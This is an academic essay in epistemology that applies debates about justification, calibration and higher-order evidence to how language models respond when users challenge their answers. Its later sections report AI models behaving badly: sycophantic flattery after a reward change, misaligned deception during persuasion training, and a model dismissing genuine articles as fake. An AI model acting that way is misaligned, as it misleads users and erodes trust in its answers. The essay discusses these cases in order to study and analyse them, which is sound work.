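Dykstra objects that Connie's good disposition plays no part in her belief because the scrambler blocks it, much as carbon dioxide keeps a match from lighting. When a pianist asks herself what Horowitz would do with a passage of Chopin, she doesn't mean what he would do if he were crippled by stage fright. So the tertiary norm should require people to show a disposition to comply with the basic norm, not just to do what someone with that disposition might happen to do. Mary satisfies this version of the norm, but Connie doesn't. Connie's case therefore doesn't prevent us from saying that Mary's belief is justified, although Dykstra leaves open that it may be merely reasonable.

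Language models complicate Dykstra's repair. A model that holds firm 95 percent of the time gives way in the other 5 percent without any scrambler. Those replies come from the same weights and settings as the rest, so they are part of the disposition, and an evaluator has to count them towards its score rather than set them aside as interference.

Heil discusses another awkward case for Williamson, which comes from Jessica Brown. Anna and Bertrand each promise to collect their grandmother from the airport, and both fail. Anna drives the route regularly, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a motorway pile-up stops traffic across the town. Bertrand is chatting up a colleague at a Christmas party and assumes, out of wishful thinking, that half an hour will be enough. Both usually form their beliefs well, so on Williamson's account Bertrand has the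 same excuse as Anna.

Heil proposes replacing the general disposition with particular ways of gaining knowledge, such as generalising from many past journeys or relying on good testimony. Anna used one of these and Bertrand didn't. This also explains why we excuse a brilliant mathematician who mixes up two variables because a colleague interrupts him, even if he is gullible and short-sighted outside mathematics. By the same reasoning, a model's good overall record wouldn't excuse a reckless reply. We would want to know how the model responds to the kind of challenge that prompted the reply.

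A broader complaint is that "excuse" is too coarse a category to capture the different ways in which a belief can be good or bad. *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (Larrauri Pertierra, 2026) modifies Williamson's framework to address this complaint. Williamson needs excuses to explain why beliefs like Mary's seem justified when they aren't, and finer distinctions could undermine that explanation. Larrauri Pertierra argues that the framework can make the distinctions and keep the explanation.

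### Why no norm removes luck

The response and the disposition might still get different verdicts if the norm required answers to be supported by the evidence rather than true. Nobody can always tell whether an answer is true, and Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, argues that changing the norm wouldn't remove this kind of problem. Every norm applies under some condition, she argues, and for any condition there are cases in which we can't tell whether it holds.

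Srinivasan's argument builds on Williamson's example of someone who feels just barely cold and correctly believes that she does. If she were very slightly warmer, she would no longer feel cold but would still believe that she did, because human dispositions to believe things don't stop exactly when the belief becomes false. Her true belief is too close to a false one to be knowledge. If we can fail to know even whether we feel cold, we can surely fail to know what our evidence supports. In *The Fragile Estate* (2013), Srinivasan traces the problem to our "coarse-grained" dispositions and describes this coarseness as an empirical fact about the kind of creatures we are.

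She calls the result normative luck, which is failing to do what you ought because of ignorance that isn't your fault. Fred wants to give to the more effective of two charities. He researches them thoroughly, but the evidence is misleading and he picks the wrong one. He breaks the norm through bad luck, and we shouldn't blame him. If the norm were instead to give to whichever charity his evidence favoured, he could break that blamelessly too, by misjudging what his evidence favoured.

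We can't find a norm so modest that careful people never break it, but Srinivasan doesn't conclude that norms are useless. A host can follow the rule of setting one more place at Passover than there will be guests, even though somebody may turn up unexpectedly.

Srinivasan's 2015 paper draws on an earlier paper about disagreement, subtitled "Some Bleak Thoughts", that she wrote with John Hawthorne. If her general argument is sound, no rule for handling disagreement is safe from bad luck. Someone trying to split the difference with her peers can misjudge who they are, and someone trying to hold firm only when she has knowledge can be wrong about whether she has it. In *Collateral Conflicts and Epistemic Norms*, Carter thinks Hawthorne and Srinivasan's view arguably implies the mixed verdict that the mathematician knows her proof is valid despite her bad disposition.

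### Rival verdicts on the mixed cases

The accounts largely agree about the careful model's answer of Sydney. In Williamson's framework, the answer is wrong but excused. Lasonen-Aarnio's test evaluates the switch positively because it came from the best feasible disposition, even though the answer is false. Under Dykstra's version of the tertiary norm, one could go further and call the switch justified.

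The stubborn model's answer of Canberra is more controversial, judging by what philosophers say about the mathematician. Lasonen-Aarnio and Williamson think a bad disposition can give her knowledge. Carter contrasts this with the view, which he attributes to Brown among others, that misleading criticism can destroy knowledge. On that view, both the belief and the disposition are bad, so there is no mixed case to explain.

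Ernest Sosa thinks both are good. In mathematics and philosophy, he argues, we often want to work out the answer for ourselves. Someone who copies a crossword solution from the next day's newspaper gets every answer right but misses the point of doing a crossword. Carter defends Sosa against the objection that the mathematician is irrational if she doesn't revise her belief at all. She needn't think she is more likely to be right than her colleagues, and their criticism may be a good reason to check the proof again. But if she wants to know the answer firsthand, she shouldn't change her mind merely because they say so.

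Sosa's defence doesn't apply to the stubborn model. A user who asks for the capital of Australia normally wants the right answer, however the model gets it. Carter likewise allows that someone with no interest in antiques can take an expert's word on whether to sell one. The defence might be stronger if the user had asked the model to check a proof without relying on anyone's authority.

The stubborn model therefore deserves credit for a correct answer and criticism for how it handles evidence. These verdicts conflict only if both are answers to the same question. In *Ambiguous Rationality*, Williamson argues that the question of what it is rational to believe has more than one meaning, and that confusing these meanings has done damage in epistemology.

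### Does the best disposition make a response right?

The best disposition to have can still produce a wrong response, at least if a right response has to be a correct answer. The careful model's answer of Sydney is an example.

Derek Parfit made a similar point about morality. In his example, a mother could give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child out of love. If the right act is always the one that does the most good, she has acted wrongly. But it might be worse if she stopped loving her child, so her act could be wrong even though it came from the best motives she could have.

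In a more everyday case from Williamson, you should water the plants if and only if they need it. Suppose your evidence makes it 80 percent likely that they do, so you water them, and it turns out they didn't need it. You responded well to your evidence, but the rule was meant to keep the plants healthy, and the quality of your evidence makes no difference to their health.

One might still want to replace the original rule with "water the plants if you have good evidence that they need it". Williamson replies that you can also have misleading evidence about what your evidence is. By the same reasoning, we would have to replace the new rule with one about evidence of evidence, then replace that one too, and so on without end. He concludes that we need the original rule as well as the ones about evidence. Likewise, knowing that a response came from the best feasible disposition doesn't tell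 us whether the answer was correct.

One could also object from the other direction that dispositional evaluation is a form of what moral philosophers call rule worship. J. J. C. Smart made this charge against utilitarians who would follow a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. On this objection, if the atlas plainly contains a misprint, we shouldn't approve of the model for following its general tendency to trust atlases.

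The answer depends on whether the model can recognise the misprint. If only we can, the model has no way to treat this atlas differently from a correct one. But if the model can too, it could have a finer disposition, which is to trust atlases except when they show signs of error. If that disposition scores better, trusting atlases without exception is no longer the best one, and doing so counts against the model even under dispositional evaluation.

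Suppose that users quote an atlas against the model's answer 100 times. The atlas is right in 90 of these cases, and in the other 10 it has a misprint and the model's answer was right. A model that always trusts the atlas ends up with 90 correct answers. Now suppose that 6 of the 10 misprinted passages seem to contradict themselves, perhaps by naming Sydney in one line and Canberra in the next, and that 2 of the 90 correct passages also seem to do so. A model that trusts the atlas except when it notices a contradiction gets

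$$(90 - 2) + 6 = 94$$

answers right. If 10 of the correct passages seemed contradictory, it would get only 86, and the exception would do more harm than good. When all errors are equally bad, an exception is worth making if the model's original answer is right in more than half of the cases that trigger it.

A model may also find exceptions where there are none. Gemini 3 treated genuine articles from 2025 as fabrications, so a general willingness to look for fakes did not help it. An exception that looks clear in one conversation still has to be justified by how it works across the others.

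This reply to the charge of rule worship assumes that a disposition is valuable only for the responses it produces. That assumption can fail when someone benefits from having a plan before the time comes to carry it out.

### Losing access to a reason

Another way to avoid mixed verdicts is to say that a warning changes which reasons a person has. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado describes Jane, who correctly works out that she owes her friend Olga 55 dollars. She then learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable without her noticing, though in fact the pill hasn't worked.

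González de Prado thinks that Jane should suspend judgment, but this seems to mean ignoring a conclusive reason, since the facts she started from still entail that she owes 55 dollars. He answers that what someone ought to believe depends only on the reasons she possesses, and that possessing a reason takes more than knowing the relevant fact. If you have no idea that Tom is allergic to apples, seeing him eat one doesn't give you a reason to call an ambulance. A layperson may know the premises of a difficult proof without having a reason to believe its conclusion, because she can't competently derive it from them.

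After learning about the pill, Jane is in much the same position as the layperson. Her premises still entail the answer, but she can no longer competently rely on them to reach it. González de Prado calls this dispossessing defeat, because the warning takes away her access to the reason without weakening it. If she suspends judgment, she responds properly to all the reasons she still has.

On this view, there is nothing wrong with Jane's response when she heeds the misleading warning, even though she gives up a true belief. She would be at fault if she kept it. The same seems to apply to the mathematician, if her colleagues' criticism means she can no longer competently rely on her proof. We would then not need to praise her belief while criticising her disposition.

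The account could also fault a single reply from a language model. Suppose a model multiplies two long numbers in one step, and the user shows it good evidence that it usually gets such products wrong. If the model simply insists on its answer, that reply is a mistake even if the product is correct. A critic could say so without first scoring the model across other conversations.

But González de Prado's explanation of the mistake still appeals to dispositions, because he takes competences to be reliable dispositions. He imagines a coroner who finds type O negative blood in samples from a crime scene, then learns that 95 percent of the samples in her laboratory have been contaminated with it. Hers happen to be clean. If she keeps her original conclusion, he says, she shows an unreliable disposition that would often lead her to misdescribe crime scenes. To judge whether she has lost her reason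 for that conclusion, we still have to decide which other cases are relevant and consider how the disposition would perform in them.

Unlike Lasonen-Aarnio's scoring, González de Prado's account works only when the doubt concerns a particular ability. Someone with reason to doubt all her abilities at once would have no competence left for responding to reasons, and he thinks we could no longer assess her responses as rational or irrational.

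A person with less serious doubts can still have some reason to trust their answer. If Jane's way of doing sums is still 80 percent reliable after the pill, she can be fairly confident in 55 because that method produced it. A model in the same position could keep its answer after a challenge and tell the user that it is less sure.

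## Plans that are best to carry out and plans that are best to adopt

If Jane's sums are still right 80 percent of the time after the pill, it seems she should be 80 percent confident in her answer of 55. Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, calls this calibrating, which means matching your confidence in a conclusion to how reliable you expect to be in reaching it. Schoenfield wants to defend calibrating, but first shows that someone who only wants accurate beliefs seems to have a good reason not to calibrate.

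Her main example is Hypoxia, in which a pilot, Aisha, correctly works out that she has enough fuel and then learns that pilots at her altitude are right only half the time. Calibrating would lower her confidence to 0.5, while steadfastness, which here means ignoring the warning, would keep it at the 0.99 that her evidence supports. Given the gauge readings, there almost certainly is enough fuel, so steadfastness would almost certainly leave her very close to the truth. Calibrating would leave her only halfway there, and she might also miss a holiday as a result.

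### How to score a degree of confidence

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. An accuracy score measures how close a credence is to the ideal, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. One common score is squared error, which for a credence of $x$ is $(1-x)^2$ if the claim is true and $x^2$ if it is false. Lower scores are better.

We usually have to compare credences before we know the truth. To do this, we can average the possible errors, weighting each by its probability. If the claim has probability $p$, the expected error is

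$$E(x) = p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Maximising expected accuracy means making this number as small as possible, and it is smallest when $x = p$. Someone who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely therefore expects a credence of 0.7 to do better than any other. Philosophers call a score with this property strictly proper, and Schoenfield's argument works with any such score. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper. Someone who is 70 percent confident would expect a credence of 0.7 to be 0.42 from the truth on average, and a credence of 1 to be only 0.3 away, so she would expect to score better by exaggerating her confidence.

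### The ranking reverses

Schoenfield has Aisha compare plans on Sunday, the day before the flight. Comparing them on Monday wouldn't show which plan is better, because a strictly proper score will make whatever credence she already has look best to her.

On Sunday, Aisha can ask how likely it is that she will have enough fuel if the gauges give certain readings. Suppose the answer is 0.99. It stays at 0.99 if she also supposes that she will be short of oxygen, because the state of her brain doesn't affect the tank. If she could perfectly carry out a plan to be 0.99 confident in the answer that the readings support, her expected error would be

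$$0.99(0.01)^2 + 0.01(0.99)^2 = 0.0099.$$

A credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so the steadfast plan wins easily.

David Christensen, who favours calibrating, once suggested in its defence that Aisha's evidence on Monday might be "I am impaired now", and that this might affect what she should believe in a way that "Aisha is impaired on Monday" does not. Schoenfield replies that this makes no difference to the Sunday comparison. On Sunday, Aisha can treat a Monday on which she learns "I am impaired now" as just a Monday on which she is impaired, and she has already allowed for that.

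But Aisha may not carry out her plan. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but if you planned the moon holiday, you would probably spend the week unhappy at home. Schoenfield concludes that we should also ask what we can expect to happen if someone adopts a plan, including how she might fail to carry it out.

If Aisha adopts the steadfast plan, she will probably end up 0.99 confident in whatever she concludes, and her conclusion will be right only half the time. Her expected error is then

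$$0.5(0.01)^2 + 0.5(0.99)^2 = 0.4901.$$

Calibrating still gives 0.25, assuming she could do it while short of oxygen. The table adds a compromise plan of being 0.7 confident in the answer the readings support.

| Aisha's plan | Expected error if she carries it out perfectly | Expected error if she adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in the supported answer | 0.0099 | 0.4901 |
| 0.7 in the supported answer | 0.0940 | 0.2900 |
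| 0.5 in each answer | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The plan that is best to carry out is the worst one to adopt. But if pilots at that altitude were right 80 percent of the time, adopting the steadfast plan would give an expected error of about 0.196, lower than the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Planning to have a credence of 0.8 in whatever the pilot concludes would lower the expected error further, to 0.16. In general, the best credence to plan for is the rate at which you expect to be right.

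The result depends on what Aisha would do if she tried to be steadfast. Schoenfield accepts that she might instead realise she can't tell which answer the readings support and stay at 0.5, in which case the two plans would tie.

The steadfast plan doesn't fail simply because it is too demanding. A sports fan's predictions are irrational if wishful thinking distorts them, even if he knows this and can't stop it. For Schoenfield, a demanding plan is bad only if we can expect better results from adopting another.

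Steel (2018), in *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It*, uses a similar argument to defend conciliation between peers. When two people who are equally good at arithmetic disagree about a restaurant bill, each could try to settle it by going back to the sum. Steel argues that we can anticipate that trying to respond to the disputed evidence will be bad for our accuracy, so we should set it aside and conciliate.

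### How ideal is the agent?

Topey argues in *Best Laid Plans* that switching from one standard to the other isn't what reverses the ranking. Even people who score plans by perfect execution have to exclude some, or the best plan would always be "believe every truth and no falsehoods". Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who developed the standard argument of this kind, exclude that plan because nobody can respond to information they don't have. They consider only plans that an agent can carry out, and which plans those are depends on how ideal we assume the agent to be.

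Suppose that Aisha has no cognitive limits and knows it. She can count on carrying out the steadfast plan, so its expected error is 0.0099 whether we ask about carrying it out or adopting it. Now suppose that she may be impaired and knows that. She can no longer count on carrying out the steadfast plan. She can still be 0.99 confident in whatever she concludes, but by either standard this has an expected error of 0.4901 and does worse than calibrating. The table therefore changes both the standard and the assumption about whether Aisha may be impaired.

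Topey proves that this holds generally. If an agent is sure to carry out a plan, adopting it and carrying it out have the same expected accuracy. If she adopts a plan that she can't carry out, she will do something else instead, which may be partly a matter of chance. But she can bring about that other thing by trying to follow the original plan. It was therefore already among the available plans, and its expected accuracy can't be higher than that of the best of them.

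The last step counts something as available even if the agent can achieve it only by aiming at something else. In Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), for example, someone who always runs half an hour late wants to leave at 10:30, so she plans to leave at 10. Leaving at 10:30 is within her power, as Topey's argument requires, but only if she plans to leave at 10. Both standards can agree on when she should end up leaving, but anyone instructing her still needs to know how she will respond to the instruction.

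If Topey is right, the disagreement about Aisha is about which human limits a theory of rationality should allow for. Schoenfield holds the sports fan to a standard he can't meet, so she must be idealising too. But why should we assume away wishful thinking and not the risk of hypoxia? One answer, which Topey finds attractive, is Christensen's point that even a perfect reasoner can have misleading evidence that she isn't perfect. This fits Aisha well, because she did the calculation correctly.

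### Plans you can only guess how to follow

Sometimes we can't be sure of carrying out any useful plan. Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, imagine a clock with a single hand and no markings. When you look at it, your best guess is equally likely to be the hand's true position or the position one step to either side. If you plan to be certain of the true position, you will end up certain of your guess, which is wrong two times out of three. A better plan is to divide your confidence equally among the true position and its two neighbours, although you will often centre them on the wrong position.

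You are certain to follow a plan exactly only if it prescribes the same credences wherever the hand is, and such a plan would stop you from learning anything by looking. Isaacs and Russell therefore allow any plan and score it by the results of adopting it. Topey's framework can describe the same case if we count the whole procedure, including its chance errors, as something you can do.

Their next example shows that a natural plan can be worse than making no use of what you see. You are waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognise your friend, but when it's a stranger, half the time you are just as sure that it's your friend. A natural plan is to be certain that it's your friend when it is, and to keep the probability at 0.5 when it isn't.

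Out of 100 arrivals, 50 will be your friend and 50 will be strangers. If you could carry out the plan perfectly, the average squared error would be 0.125, half of what you would get by staying at 0.5 throughout. But you will mistake 25 of the strangers for your friend and be certain about them too. The average error from adopting the plan is

$$\frac{50(0) + 25(1) + 25(0.25)}{100} = 0.3125,$$

which is worse than the 0.25 you would get by ignoring the person's face. Isaacs and Russell show that the best plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it's your friend when it is, and to be certain that it's a stranger when it is one. Of the 75 people you take for your friend, 50 really are, so 2/3 is right for that group. The average error falls to about 0.167.

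In these examples, the same plan is best under every strictly proper score. But when someone can reach only a few states of belief, the best plan can depend on how bad we think confident errors are. Suppose a man's brother is applying to a music school and will have a 90 percent chance of admission if he wins a competition. The man is too emotionally involved to hold a credence of 0.9. If he aims for 0.8 or more, he ends up certain of admission, and if he aims for something in the middle, he ends up at 0.5. After a win, certainty is better by squared error, because its expected error is 0.1 rather than 0.25. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood, so 0.5 is better by that score.

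### Should we judge beliefs by their results?

Scoring a plan by what happens when someone adopts it treats a change of belief rather like an action, which can give strange results. *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* mentions a case in which your evidence obviously entails some claim, but you also learn that God will make all your other beliefs true if you deny it. Adopting a plan to deny the claim would make you far more accurate overall, but denying it still seems irrational.

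Carr (2019) argues in *A modesty proposal* that the same problem arises without divine bribes. If you adopt a credence of 0.7 in some claim, you make it true that your credence is 0.7. If we judge credences by the results of adopting them, you should then be certain that your credence is 0.7, so it could never be rational to be unsure about your own state of mind. Carr instead proposes scoring a credence like a forecast written on a card, by asking how accurate the forecast would be in any possible situation, including those in which nobody believes it.

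Carr objects that Greaves and Wallace combine the two approaches without a good reason. They score credences like forecasts on cards, but they build their decision problem around the evidence that a particular agent will receive. In a case like the unmarked clock, this implausibly requires an ideal thinker to be certain what her evidence is. Carr sketches a framework that treats credences and evidence in the same way and lets an ideal thinker be uncertain of her evidence, though she leaves many details open.

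Her criticism seems to threaten the idea of scoring plans by adoption even more than it threatens Greaves and Wallace. Nobody can fail to carry out a forecast on a card, so a theory that scores only forecasts has no obvious way to count Aisha's risk of miscalculating. But we could do as Lasonen-Aarnio's scoring does and count that risk while leaving out other consequences, such as God's bribe.

Lasonen-Aarnio also weights outcomes differently. Expected accuracy weights each outcome by how probable the planner takes it to be, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio asks how well a disposition actually does across the relevant cases. Suppose that Aisha learned about the risk from a flight manual with a misprint, and that pilots at her altitude are really right 95 percent of the time. Given what she knows, she should still plan for a credence of 0.5. But if the relevant cases are flights at that altitude with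 that manual, being 0.99 confident in whatever she concludes gives an average error of only about 0.049, so ignoring the manual is the better disposition. If the relevant cases include flights with all sorts of manuals, most of them accurate, trusting the manual could again be the better disposition.

An evaluator who counts actual successes can criticise a planner who did her best with bad information. If the evaluator uses expected accuracy instead, they need to say whose expectations count, which becomes harder when someone other than the planner carries out the plan.

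### When one party chooses and another executes

*Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* describes a hypothetical agent, Pria, who is perfectly rational but knows nothing yet about the world. She is programming a robot, and her program will completely determine what the robot believes on any evidence. If the robot has good evidence of rain and is then warned that its reasoning is faulty, Pria should want it to keep believing in rain. The warning doesn't make rain any less likely, and her program guarantees that the robot will have the belief she chose.

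Giving directions to a confused stranger is different. The quickest and prettiest route to the station may go through back alleys, but if you describe it to her, she will probably get lost and miss her train. The longer, uglier route is better to recommend, because the value of your advice depends on what she will do with it.

The developer of a language model is usually closer to the person giving directions. Suppose that users challenge 100 of a model's answers, 70 of them right, and that the user is right whenever the model is wrong. "Give way only when you are wrong" would be the ideal instruction, since a model that carried it out perfectly would finish with 100 correct answers. But if the model always takes itself to be right, it will hold firm every time and finish with 70. Now suppose that users quote a source against 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 5 of the 70 right ones. A model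 that gives way only to quoted sources will finish with

$$65 + 20 = 85$$

correct answers. If it can reliably follow this second instruction, the developer should choose it, although it is worse than the first as a plan to carry out.

Aisha has to predict her own failures from statistics about other pilots, whereas a developer can run the model on many conversations and count its errors. Isaacs and Russell compare the subject to robot design, where we want to build the best believing machine from a limited stock of mental parts. How the machine forms beliefs is what matters in the end, and this may be very different from what its official rule prescribes.

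Other parts of the argument don't transfer so easily. Topey points out that even if Aisha should make a certain plan on Sunday, we need a further assumption to conclude that she should stick to it on Monday. By then she has new evidence and may see no reason to defer to her earlier self. A developer who wants to predict what a model will do can ignore that question and look at how the model responds. But to call the response rational, we would need a reason to think that the developer's earlier choice determines what the model should believe now.

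Topey's proof also assumes that the agent herself judges which plans she can carry out. A developer may know that a model is poor at arithmetic even when nothing in the conversation suggests it. The developer would then judge the steadfast plan unavailable, although the model's own information gives it no reason to doubt that it could carry the plan out.

A policy can also be the best one to adopt even if some of the answers it produces are unjustified. Suppose a developer knows that nearly all the users of a medical service are specialists, and builds a model that changes its answer whenever a user disagrees. This could be the most accurate policy available. But if the model has no information about who its users are, a bare "that's wrong" may not justify changing a particular answer, and the reply would count as sycophantic even though the policy was well chosen. One could object that the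 model does have the developer's information in another form, since its weights now reflect how often such users are right.

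## Does training make the disposition the right thing to judge?

A model's weights can reflect how reliable its users are because training on some conversations changes how the model responds in others. Developers score its replies in a sample of conversations, and the resulting changes to the weights also determine how it responds to challenges nobody anticipated. That seems a good reason to judge the disposition, since the disposition is what the developers made. But a disposition can score well in training and still do badly on Lasonen-Aarnio's test.

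### How ratings become a disposition

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a base model on example responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system rates them. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating, called a reward, combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

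Suppose the prompt is the Canberra exchange, ending with a challenge. The model writes ten replies, of which seven keep Canberra and three switch to Sydney. If the seven get higher rewards, the next adjustment makes replies like them more probable. But the same weights also help to produce the model's replies about Turkey. Imagine an absurdly simple model in which one weight, $w$, fixes the probability of holding firm in every conversation:

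$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}.$$

When $w$ is 0.85, the model holds firm 70 percent of the time. If training on Canberra raises $w$ to 2.2, the model will hold firm 90 percent of the time about both Canberra and Istanbul, even though nobody rated its replies about Istanbul. Real models have billions of weights, so they can learn to treat the two conversations differently, but only if something in training pushes them to and they can tell the conversations apart.

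Leaving out technical refinements, the aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. Let $q(c)$ be the share of training conversations that are $c$, $P(y \mid c)$ the probability that the model gives reply $y$, and $R(c, y)$ the reward for that reply. The average is then

$$J = \sum_c q(c) \sum_y P(y \mid c)\, R(c, y).$$

This has the same form as Lasonen-Aarnio's score, $S(D) = \sum_i r_i V_i(D)$, though neither she nor OpenAI draws the comparison.

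| Lasonen-Aarnio's test | Training |
|---|---|
| Relevant cases, with weights $r_i$ | Training conversations, with shares $q(c)$ |
| Value of the belief or choice in each case | Average reward for the model's replies in each conversation |
| The best feasible disposition | The pattern of replies that training arrives at |

If each pair matched, training would produce exactly the disposition that her test recommends. In practice, any of them can fail to match.

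### Where training and the test come apart

The training conversations may leave out cases where the user is right. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes a template for training a model to resist persuasion. The model sees a question and a message arguing for a wrong answer. The target response gives the correct answer, names the rhetorical tactic in the message, and ends by maintaining the answer. A model could fit these examples by learning to dismiss every argument as rhetoric, including a user's accurate quotation from an atlas.

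Adding sound corrections to a training set that lacks them can change which disposition scores best. Suppose a training set contains 100 misleading challenges to right answers. A model that always holds firm gets all 100 replies right, and so does one that holds firm only when its answer is right. If half of the challenges are instead sound corrections of wrong answers, the first model gets only 50 right, while the second still gets all 100.

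*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) builds a mixed training set for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some examples reward correct answers before any persuasion, some reward rejecting misleading persuasion, and some reward accepting persuasion towards the right answer. The paper also separately measures the percentage of right answers that become wrong and the percentage of wrong answers that become right. A mixed set removes the advantage of always standing firm, although it still can't cover every kind of challenge a user might make.

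A reward can also measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

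Some made-up numbers show how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose that keeping a right answer under challenge scores 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while giving way scores 0 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share $a$ of the reward and accuracy the rest, giving way earns more when

$$0.9a > (1-a) + 0.3a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad a > 0.625.$$

Approval does no harm in this conversation when it makes up a quarter of the reward, but when it makes up three quarters, abandoning the right answer earns more reward than keeping it. Anything that weakens the accuracy signal also shifts the reward toward abandoning the right answer, even if the approval signal doesn't change.

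The failure OpenAI describes included flattery, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions, so it is only indirect evidence about factual disputes. But rewarding a result regardless of how the model achieves it has caused problems elsewhere too. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to persuade rather than to resist persuasion. When the reward depended only on how far beliefs shifted, whether or not the model was honest, misaligned behaviour increased substantially. Some of the models' fabrications came from deception and others from hallucination.

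Even with the right conversations and the right reward, training may not produce the best feasible disposition, because it can reward only replies that the model produces. Suppose that asking the user for a source would be the best response to a certain challenge, but the model does this only once in 10,000 replies. If training samples 1,000 replies, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will ask for a source. The persuasion study found that a stronger starting model, explicit guidance about strategy and a better reward could together improve both alignment and persuasiveness. This suggests that models trained only on results had missed approaches that were both more persuasive and more honest.

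### Good effects and good manifestations

Lasonen-Aarnio's test doesn't count a belief's good effects on other beliefs as success, so a reply that pleases the user isn't partly successful just because a pleased user may go on to learn more from the model. She uses an example from Sophie Horowitz to explain why. A woman is so afraid of spiders that believing some are nearby will almost certainly lead her to form botched beliefs about many other topics. She has plenty of evidence that there are spiders nearby, but she manages to believe that there are none. Being disposed to believe this regardless of the evidence may be very good for the rest of her beliefs.

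Lasonen-Aarnio still counts it as a bad disposition, because it directly produces a false belief that goes against the evidence. Her evaluation leaves out the benefit to the woman's other beliefs. A disposition's success is easy to confuse with its good effects, and she says her own earlier statements of the view didn't clearly distinguish them.

Suppose a user insists the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model agrees, the user stays and asks ten more questions, nine of which the model answers correctly. If the model sticks with Canberra, the user leaves. Giving way leads to nine correct answers, compared with one for holding firm. A reward that counted everything later in the conversation would favour giving way, but Lasonen-Aarnio's score would count only the reply about Australia, which is wrong if the model gives way.

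A developer could answer that the goal was always to please the user. Lasonen-Aarnio lets the evaluator choose what counts as success, so a habit of agreeing could be an excellent disposition for winning approval, though it would still be a poor one for giving correct answers.

Effects are sometimes relevant too. Lasonen-Aarnio describes an employer who, because of a subconscious bias, only glances at a candidate's CV and misses a relevant degree. His belief that she is unsuitable may fit the evidence he has, but we can criticise how he gathers evidence, partly because it is a poor way of getting knowledge. Similarly, a model that could look up the capital after a challenge but never does has a bad habit, even if its reply is reasonable given the text it has.

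### Does it matter where a disposition came from?

Lasonen-Aarnio's test is based on what a disposition does, so the disposition's origin doesn't directly affect the result. Lobelia's dogmatism would be no better if her upbringing excused it, and a model that gives way too easily has a bad disposition even though its developers are responsible for it.

A disposition doesn't have to be an entrenched part of someone's character. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that an unkind person may have a soft spot, and that someone still learning to be kind may show kindness unreliably. The disposition a person shows on the occasion is what matters. So a habit that a model acquired in last week's training counts as much as one it has had since pretraining.

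She says, however, that a belief wouldn't properly be hers if an external force took over her mind and put her brain into the state of believing it. Training differs from that force because it creates the dispositions that later produce a model's replies, much as an upbringing does, whereas the force bypasses her dispositions. A closer parallel would be a developer who intercepted the model's reply and replaced it with "You're right, it's Sydney." We would learn nothing from that replacement about how the model handles challenges.

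Functionalist philosophers give history a larger role. Kelp (2022), in *Defeat and proficiencies*, explains functions with a feedback loop. Hearts pump blood, which keeps animals alive long enough to reproduce, and this explains why there are still hearts. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function. Similarly, you have the ability to score free throws in basketball if you shoot the way you do because it has led to scoring. If you throw the ball straight up and hidden helpers with wind machines blow it into the basket, you don't have the ability, however often you score.

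In *Defeat*, Simion applies this idea to belief. On her view, a belief is justified, at least initially, if and only if it comes from a properly functioning process whose function is to generate knowledge. A process functions properly when it works in a way that generates knowledge in normal conditions. It can function properly and still produce a false belief when conditions aren't normal.

Reinforcement learning has its own feedback loop, since a way of replying persists because it was rewarded. Suppose one developer rewards correct answers and another rewards confident-sounding ones. All the confident replies in training happen to be correct too, and the two models end up with identical weights. They will hold firm in exactly the same conversations, so they score the same on Lasonen-Aarnio's test over the same relevant cases. On a functionalist account, though, only the first model's way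 of replying seems to have the function of giving correct answers, because the second model's was rewarded for sounding confident.

Rewarding approval doesn't necessarily produce a model like the second one. If the raters are geography teachers who approve of answers because they are correct, correctness helps explain why the model's habits survived. The problem arises when the raters would have approved of the answers even if they were wrong.

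Two models with identical weights and settings are equally likely to give any particular reply, so a difference in their training history can't matter to a user. That history is more useful when we don't know everything a model will do. If we learn that a model's firmness developed because it sounded confident, we should test the model on questions where it would sound confident and be wrong.

History can also affect Lasonen-Aarnio's test by changing which cases count as normal. She suggests that thinkers in surroundings that seem strange to us can still have good dispositions, if those dispositions do well in cases that are fairly normal for them. Developers always release a model after its training data ends, so users will normally show it things newer than its data. This counts against defending Gemini 3's disbelief in articles from 2025 on the grounds that a world without such articles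 was normal for a model trained on earlier data.

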